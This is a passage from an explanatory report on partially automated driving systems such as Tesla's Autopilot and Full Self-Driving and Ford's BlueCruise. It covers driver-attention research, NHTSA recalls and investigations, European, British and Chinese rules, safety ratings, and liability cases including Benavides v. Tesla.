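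Trust rose in all three groups, and the instructions had no detectable effect on how it rose. People whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering. This fits the idea that people gradually come to believe they don't need to watch a car that drives smoothly, but the correlation cannot show which came first. Mind-wandering could also have increased trust, because people who daydream notice fewer of the small errors that might have reduced it.

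Drivers who had learned about the system's capabilities reacted faster than those who had learned about its limits, although the researchers had expected the explanation of limits to produce the fastest takeovers. Neither group reacted significantly faster than drivers given minimal instructions. The drivers who had learned about capabilities also monitored the car's display more, which could help them notice a takeover request but would not necessarily help them see a stopped truck.

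With 15 to 20 drivers per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested a single short drive, so better or repeated training might do more. However, some of the Volvo employees crashed even after explicit warnings that the car would not detect obstacles. A brief explanation seems to influence drivers less than the experience of a car that keeps working.

Another recent experiment, however, found no systematic delay in responding to takeover requests among people who trusted the automation more, although it could not rule out a modest one. Drivers who trust a car only to do what it can do may still respond promptly to such requests.

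If experience shapes expectations more than instruction does, training could let drivers experience a failure. Having taken over before seemed to help drivers in the Munich experiment and in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined. In a short session in a simulator or on a closed track, new owners could watch their car fail to brake. The effect might fade over months of uneventful driving, so researchers would need to retest drivers long afterward.

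### Showing what the car has detected

Silent failures are hard to catch partly because drivers cannot tell what the car has detected. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested displays that show them. Forty-eight drivers used a simulator with an augmented-reality head-up display, which overlays graphics on the view of the road.

One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected. A second saw a green line showing the path the car planned to follow over the next three to five seconds, along with its stopping distance. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver then faced six silent failures, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path went through the hazard, or both.

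The boxes most improved drivers' own ratings of their situational awareness, while the planned path most increased trust. The analysis suggested that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. If so, showing drivers what the car has detected may be more useful for safety than showing them what it plans to do, since the experiment gives no reason to think that more trust helps when the system is failing. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved responses to silent failures, so showing the path may be useful too.

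This approach comes close to Bainbridge's recommendation that automation should fail obviously. A line running through a pedestrian is a much clearer sign of failure than a car that hasn't slowed down yet. A missing box is less obvious, because the driver has to notice that something is absent. Drivers might also start checking for boxes instead of hazards and fail to look closely at anything the car has not marked.

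Six failures in one session probably taught the participants to look for missing boxes. Owners might see thousands of correct boxes before one that matters is missing, which is the same vigilance problem. The sample was also small, with six people for each combination of display and lighting, and all were between 23 and 42. A windscreen display doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone, so it would have to be combined with reminders.

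### Limiting where and how fast the system works

The most direct way to reduce the need for attention is to prevent drivers from using the automation in places it cannot handle, as Ford does with BlueCruise's hands-free mode. Most evidence for such limits comes from individual crashes, which can show what situations a limit would exclude but not how many crashes the limit would prevent.

In two of the six crashes of privately owned cars that the NTSB investigated, a truck crossed the highway in front of a Tesla. A system restricted to highways without crossing traffic would have been off in both. The drivers might still have missed the trucks, but they would have been steering and would have had more reason to look. The other four crashes, including both with BlueCruise, happened on highways with entrance and exit ramps, so the restriction would have made no difference.

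Speed limits could help in some of those cases. The NTSB found that if the Ford in Philadelphia had been travelling at the speed limit, its collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. A lower speed also gives a distracted driver more time to look up and, unlike a reminder, does not need the driver to respond.

Restrictions may also make drivers less attentive, because they confine the automation to easy roads, where it rarely fails and drivers are most inclined to do something else. A restricted system could therefore fail less often per mile while its driver misses a larger share of the failures. To find out whether a new restriction still reduces crashes, a manufacturer could introduce it in a random selection of cars first, then compare their crash rate on the affected roads with that of the other equipped cars,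 including crashes during manual driving.

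## Rules, ratings and legal liability

A government can make carmakers meet a standard before they sell a car, or it can wait for crashes and then press for a recall. Europe and China mostly set standards in advance for partial automation, while the United States relies on recalls. There is little evidence so far that either approach prevents crashes. The European and Chinese rules are too new to judge, and the US regulator has not published the data that would show whether its largest recall involving partial automation worked.

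### No US standard for driver monitoring

US carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which covers driver monitoring in partially automated cars. A company can therefore sell a Level 2 car that monitors its driver poorly. In 2021 Congress told the transportation department to research driver monitoring and write a rule if it judged one appropriate. The department had not issued one by March 2026, when the NTSB published its report on the two BlueCruise crashes.

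NTSB chair Homendy complained in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that US carmakers "create and test to their own standards". She owns a partially automated Subaru and often uses its adaptive cruise control, but avoids lane centering for fear of getting distracted.

The NTSB can only recommend. In letters sent that April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. The monitoring would have to do three things:

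- warn about short glances away that add up over time
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it
- repeat its alerts soon enough to keep the driver's eyes from staying off the road

The first would address the San Antonio driver's glances at the console, and the second the blind spot that investigators found after the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB also wants new Level 2 cars to record driver alerts and system faults, and wants the transportation department to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds for automation.

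It asked Ford to fix the same monitoring problems in new vehicles, set tighter speed tolerances and make BlueCruise work only when automatic emergency braking is on. The braking requirement is sensible, but it probably would not have prevented either crash, given what Ford told investigators about the limits of emergency braking.

Similar requests have achieved little. In 2017 the NTSB asked for standard crash data and for reports of the miles driven with automation on. It closed those recommendations in 2026, classifying the response as unacceptable, and replaced them with new ones.

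### Regulating through defect cases

NHTSA can act without a specific standard, because federal law requires manufacturers to recall cars with a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. The agency starts with a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis. If it finds a defect and the company refuses to recall the cars, a panel considers whether to force a recall (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*).

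This lets the agency deal with a problem that no rule covers. But a case usually begins after people have crashed, and it covers only one company's cars. The agency also has to show that the car is defective, even though the driver was supposed to be watching.

NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation, opened after the 2016 Williston crash, ended in January 2017 without a recall. Investigators had not identified "a safety-related defect trend", according to Cars.com's *NHTSA: No Recall for Tesla's Autopilot*. They also reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla introduced automated steering. The consultancy Quality Control Systems later obtained the data and showed that this result depended on cars with missing mileage records.

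### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. This time it concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on its use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency treated the resulting misuse as foreseeable, which made it a problem with the design as well as the drivers.

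Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. In its recall report, published by NHTSA, the company admitted that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It also said that it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

The remedy was a software update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts. The last column combines the agency's concerns with limits apparent from the changes themselves.

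| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that they have cancelled the steering | A setting that also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default on recalled cars, and drivers can change it while driving |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers can still use it there |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching it on | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed how sensitive this was |
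| Drivers withdraw from the driving task | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts are too small | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the automated steering had been cancelled by accident. None involved a reported injury. With the cabin camera covered, agency testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

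These 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, though it may still have reduced it. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year or so to August 2023, about 17 a month, compared with fewer than five a month in the four and a half months after the recall. That comparison overstates the drop, because the later count was preliminary and included only cars that already had the update, which many received weeks after the recall began.

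NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, and for the number of warnings. With the mileage and matching crash counts, researchers could compare the two groups fairly and test whether the update reduced crashes. They could also see whether owners used Autopilot less once the checks became stricter.

Before the answer came, Koopman told Transport Topics, in *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". The optional setting supports his criticism, because a safeguard against drivers' mistakes is much weaker if drivers have to find it in a menu.

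By January 2026, 98.8 percent of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a dealer visit could reach so many cars. But the figure doesn't measure how many drivers now watch the road. The recall query appears to still be open.

### The Full Self-Driving investigations

Tesla's Full Self-Driving was the subject of three other federal inquiries in March 2026, as Electrek reported. None appears to have concluded.

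| Inquiry | Cars covered | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in poor visibility | 3.2 million | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026 |
| Red lights and wrong lanes | 2.9 million | Opened in October 2025, with meetings between NHTSA and Tesla in the months to April 2026 |
| Tesla's crash reporting | Not stated | Under way in March 2026 |

Tesla's software is supposed to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions have degraded the cameras' view, and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and says the agency will analyse six more incidents. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

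Tesla began developing an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that Tesla under-reported such crashes for part of the period because of limits in its data. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't show how common the failure is, but even if it is rare, a warning just before impact comes too late to help the driver.

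The traffic violations case is a stronger challenge to the idea that supervision makes up for the system's errors. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Some cars reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove into the intersection while the light was still red, and others moved into an oncoming lane with little warning.

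A driver who sees the car wait correctly at a red light has no reason to expect it to start moving while the light is still red. Investigators are therefore examining whether drivers had enough time to intervene. This is close to Koopman's argument that a car is defective if it swerves faster than people can correct. Most of the 58 reports are complaints from owners, who may misremember what happened or whether they or the car was in control.

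NHTSA does close cases when it finds little harm. In April 2026 it ended an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets users move an empty car by phone, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The agency had received reports of about 100 crashes, all minor and without injuries, and Tesla had updated the software.

### European and UN rules

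Since July 2026, the European Union has required every new car sold there to have a system that warns visually distracted drivers, whether or not the car has any automation. The requirement had applied to newly approved models since July 2024. It is part of a package of safety rules, also covering emergency braking, speed assistance and other equipment, that the European Commission expected to save 25,000 lives by 2038. That forecast does not isolate the effect of distraction warnings, and crash data for them will take years to accumulate.

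UN Regulation 171 deals specifically with Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance. Carmakers must show an approval authority that the system monitors the driver, escalates its warnings and limits further use after prolonged inattention. They must also report safety-critical events once the cars are on the road. These reports could let European authorities check how well driver monitoring works in use, which US regulators mostly learn from crash reports.

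Existing rules did not cover everything Tesla's Full Self-Driving does, so the company used an EU procedure for new technology. One country can approve such a system provisionally, other countries may then accept that approval, and member states vote on whether to extend it to the whole bloc. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that eight EU countries allowed it by October 2026 and that a vote could come as early as December.

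The emails Reuters obtained suggest that approval before sale is not always as independent as it sounds. Tesla disputed RDW's €365,000 bill and argued that its own test reports should replace tests that an inspector witnessed. RDW offered to observe some tests remotely, and an employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW could reduce its own work. A regulator that relies more on the applicant's own tests is less likely to find a weakness the applicant missed. Still, a company may reasonably question a bill, and the emails do not show that RDW approved an unsafe system.

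### Britain and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. Level 2 systems can't qualify, however well they drive, because they require a driver to monitor them.

When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat has immunity from most driving offences, and a company is responsible for how the car drives. If the car asks that person to take over, the immunity ends after a transition period. The government plans to bring the full system into force in late 2027. A Level 2 driver has no such immunity and is responsible even for failures that come without warning.

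China tightened its rules after a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025, killing three students. The car had been using driver assistance shortly before it hit a barrier. The next month the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and to stop testing unfinished features on customers through software updates. The mandatory Level 2 standard goes further by requiring carmakers to pass tests to sell new models, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, so its effectiveness is still unknown.

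### Limits on product names

When NHTSA closed its investigation, it criticised the name "Autopilot" because the name "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". The agency noted that other companies tend to use words such as "assist" or "team". Tesla's recall did not change the name.

Other authorities have been stricter. Chinese officials told carmakers in 2025 to avoid terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertising for Level 2 cars. Britain's act makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could make people think it can safely drive itself when it is not authorised to do so. California's motor vehicle department found Tesla's use of "Autopilot" misleading and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla dropped the term from its marketing there.

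Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading in October 2026, even with "Supervised" added. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). It still uses the name "Full Self-Driving" in the United States.

Renaming a system may matter less than changing the rest of the sales pitch. On its German page, Tesla still promises that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and calls the system seven times safer than human drivers, a comparison that Reuters found unsound. In the IIHS survey, users of the blandly named Super Cruise were the most likely to treat their cars as self-driving. Banning a misleading name has no downside for the public, but no study has shown that it makes drivers more attentive.

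Germany obtained a more concrete change in the same talks. Tesla agreed to cap the system's speed at 10 percent above the legal limit, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allowed up to 50 percent. On a road with a 100 km/h limit, the maximum would fall from 150 to 110 km/h. The car's braking distance from the lower speed is about 46 percent shorter, regardless of how attentive the driver is.

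### Ratings as pressure without law

A poor safety rating from Euro NCAP or IIHS can make a car harder to sell, although neither organization can ban it. Buyers compare ratings and manufacturers advertise good ones, so companies have a reason to add equipment that no law requires. Rating criteria can also change faster than laws.

IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards in March 2024. It rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one (from Lexus) acceptable and none good. The poor systems included Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla's Full Self-Driving and BlueCruise. IIHS looked at how well each system monitored the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly it escalated reminders, and whether it worked with the seat belt unfastened or emergency braking off.

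These ratings measure whether a car has safeguards that experts consider sensible, not how often it crashes, and a good rating has not been shown to reduce crashes. A poor rating also does a manufacturer relatively little harm if the same car can still win the institute's main safety award, which has depended on crash protection, crash prevention and headlights.

Automatic emergency braking is a better precedent. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make it standard on nearly all new cars by 2022, without waiting for a regulation, and most did. Studies had already linked the technology to far fewer rear-end crashes, which the companies could advertise, whereas a camera that repeatedly alerts inattentive drivers is harder to advertise.

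### Does strict monitoring discourage use?

Carmakers have a reason not to monitor drivers too strictly, because drivers annoyed by reminders may switch the automation off and lose whatever protection it offers. Elon Musk has gone further, saying that drivers turn the system off so they can look at their phones without getting a warning. If he is right, stricter monitoring could leave drivers still distracted but without automated steering.

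The safer automation makes driving, the more safety is lost when drivers use it less. Its overall benefit is proportional to the share of miles on which drivers use it, multiplied by the reduction in crashes on those miles. Suppose Tesla's figure of 45 percent fewer major collisions on highways were entirely due to Full Self-Driving, and stricter monitoring raised it to 55 percent. Use could then fall by 18 percent before the overall benefit shrank (0.45/0.55 = 0.82). If the automation has no safety benefit, which the independent studies cannot rule out, lower use would reduce convenience but not safety.

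Most owners in the survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli welcomed monitoring, but some drivers resent it. The survey probably understates this annoyance, because it covered regular users and so left out people who disliked the reminders enough to stop using the system.

How much alerts annoy drivers also depends on the sensor. In the month-long Tesla trial, about half of the initial alerts that researchers could check went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Better sensors could reduce these pointless alerts while catching more real inattention, so stricter monitoring need not annoy drivers more.

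None of this directly tests Musk's claim. A randomised trial of stricter reminders could test it, if the trial also counted crashes during manual driving. Until a carmaker publishes one, his claim is a reason to measure what drivers do after monitoring changes, but a poor reason to reject stricter monitoring in advance.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

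McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot work on a road it was not designed for, and that the company's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system. McGee, who had settled separately, testified that he had "trusted the technology too much".

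In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The verdict shows that a jury can blame both the driver and the manufacturer for a crash. It does not bind other courts, and Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023. Tesla has also settled cases, including the one over the death in Mountain View, and settlements do not decide who is legally liable.

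The threat of damages might persuade a company to improve its driver monitoring even without a rule. In this case Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded. But lawsuits are a slow way to correct a design. The verdict came six years after the crash, and Tesla had replaced its software many times in between.

### The moral crumple zone

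Criminal cases have mostly targeted the person behind the wheel. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation. The operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber.

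The person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had limited control over what it did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person shields the system and its makers from blame much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

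The Tempe crash fits Elish's description quite well. Uber's decisions had weakened both the car's braking and the supervision of its operators, but only the operator faced charges. Elish's argument holds even if the operator was at fault, as long as she carried more of the blame than her share of control justified.

One argument for holding drivers responsible is that they accept the duty to supervise. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that Tesla has repeatedly said Autopilot is for an attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Some people also misuse the system knowingly. The Philadelphia driver, for example, had drunk heavily and was driving far above the speed limit. Calling every such driver a scapegoat would excuse choices that are dangerous in any car.

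This reply works best for drinking, speeding and defeating the sensors, which drivers can decide not to do. It is weaker for lapses of attention, because agreeing to watch continuously does not make it any easier, even for a driver who sincerely tries. If a manufacturer knows that many drivers will fail to keep watching, a warning in the manual may shift the legal blame to them without reducing crashes.

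Holding one party responsible also need not excuse another. The Miami jury had to divide the compensation into percentages, but a prosecutor can charge a reckless driver while a regulator orders a recall of the same car. Punishment may deter someone from drinking before a trip, but only the manufacturer can stop a 0.2-second look at the road from resetting the timer.
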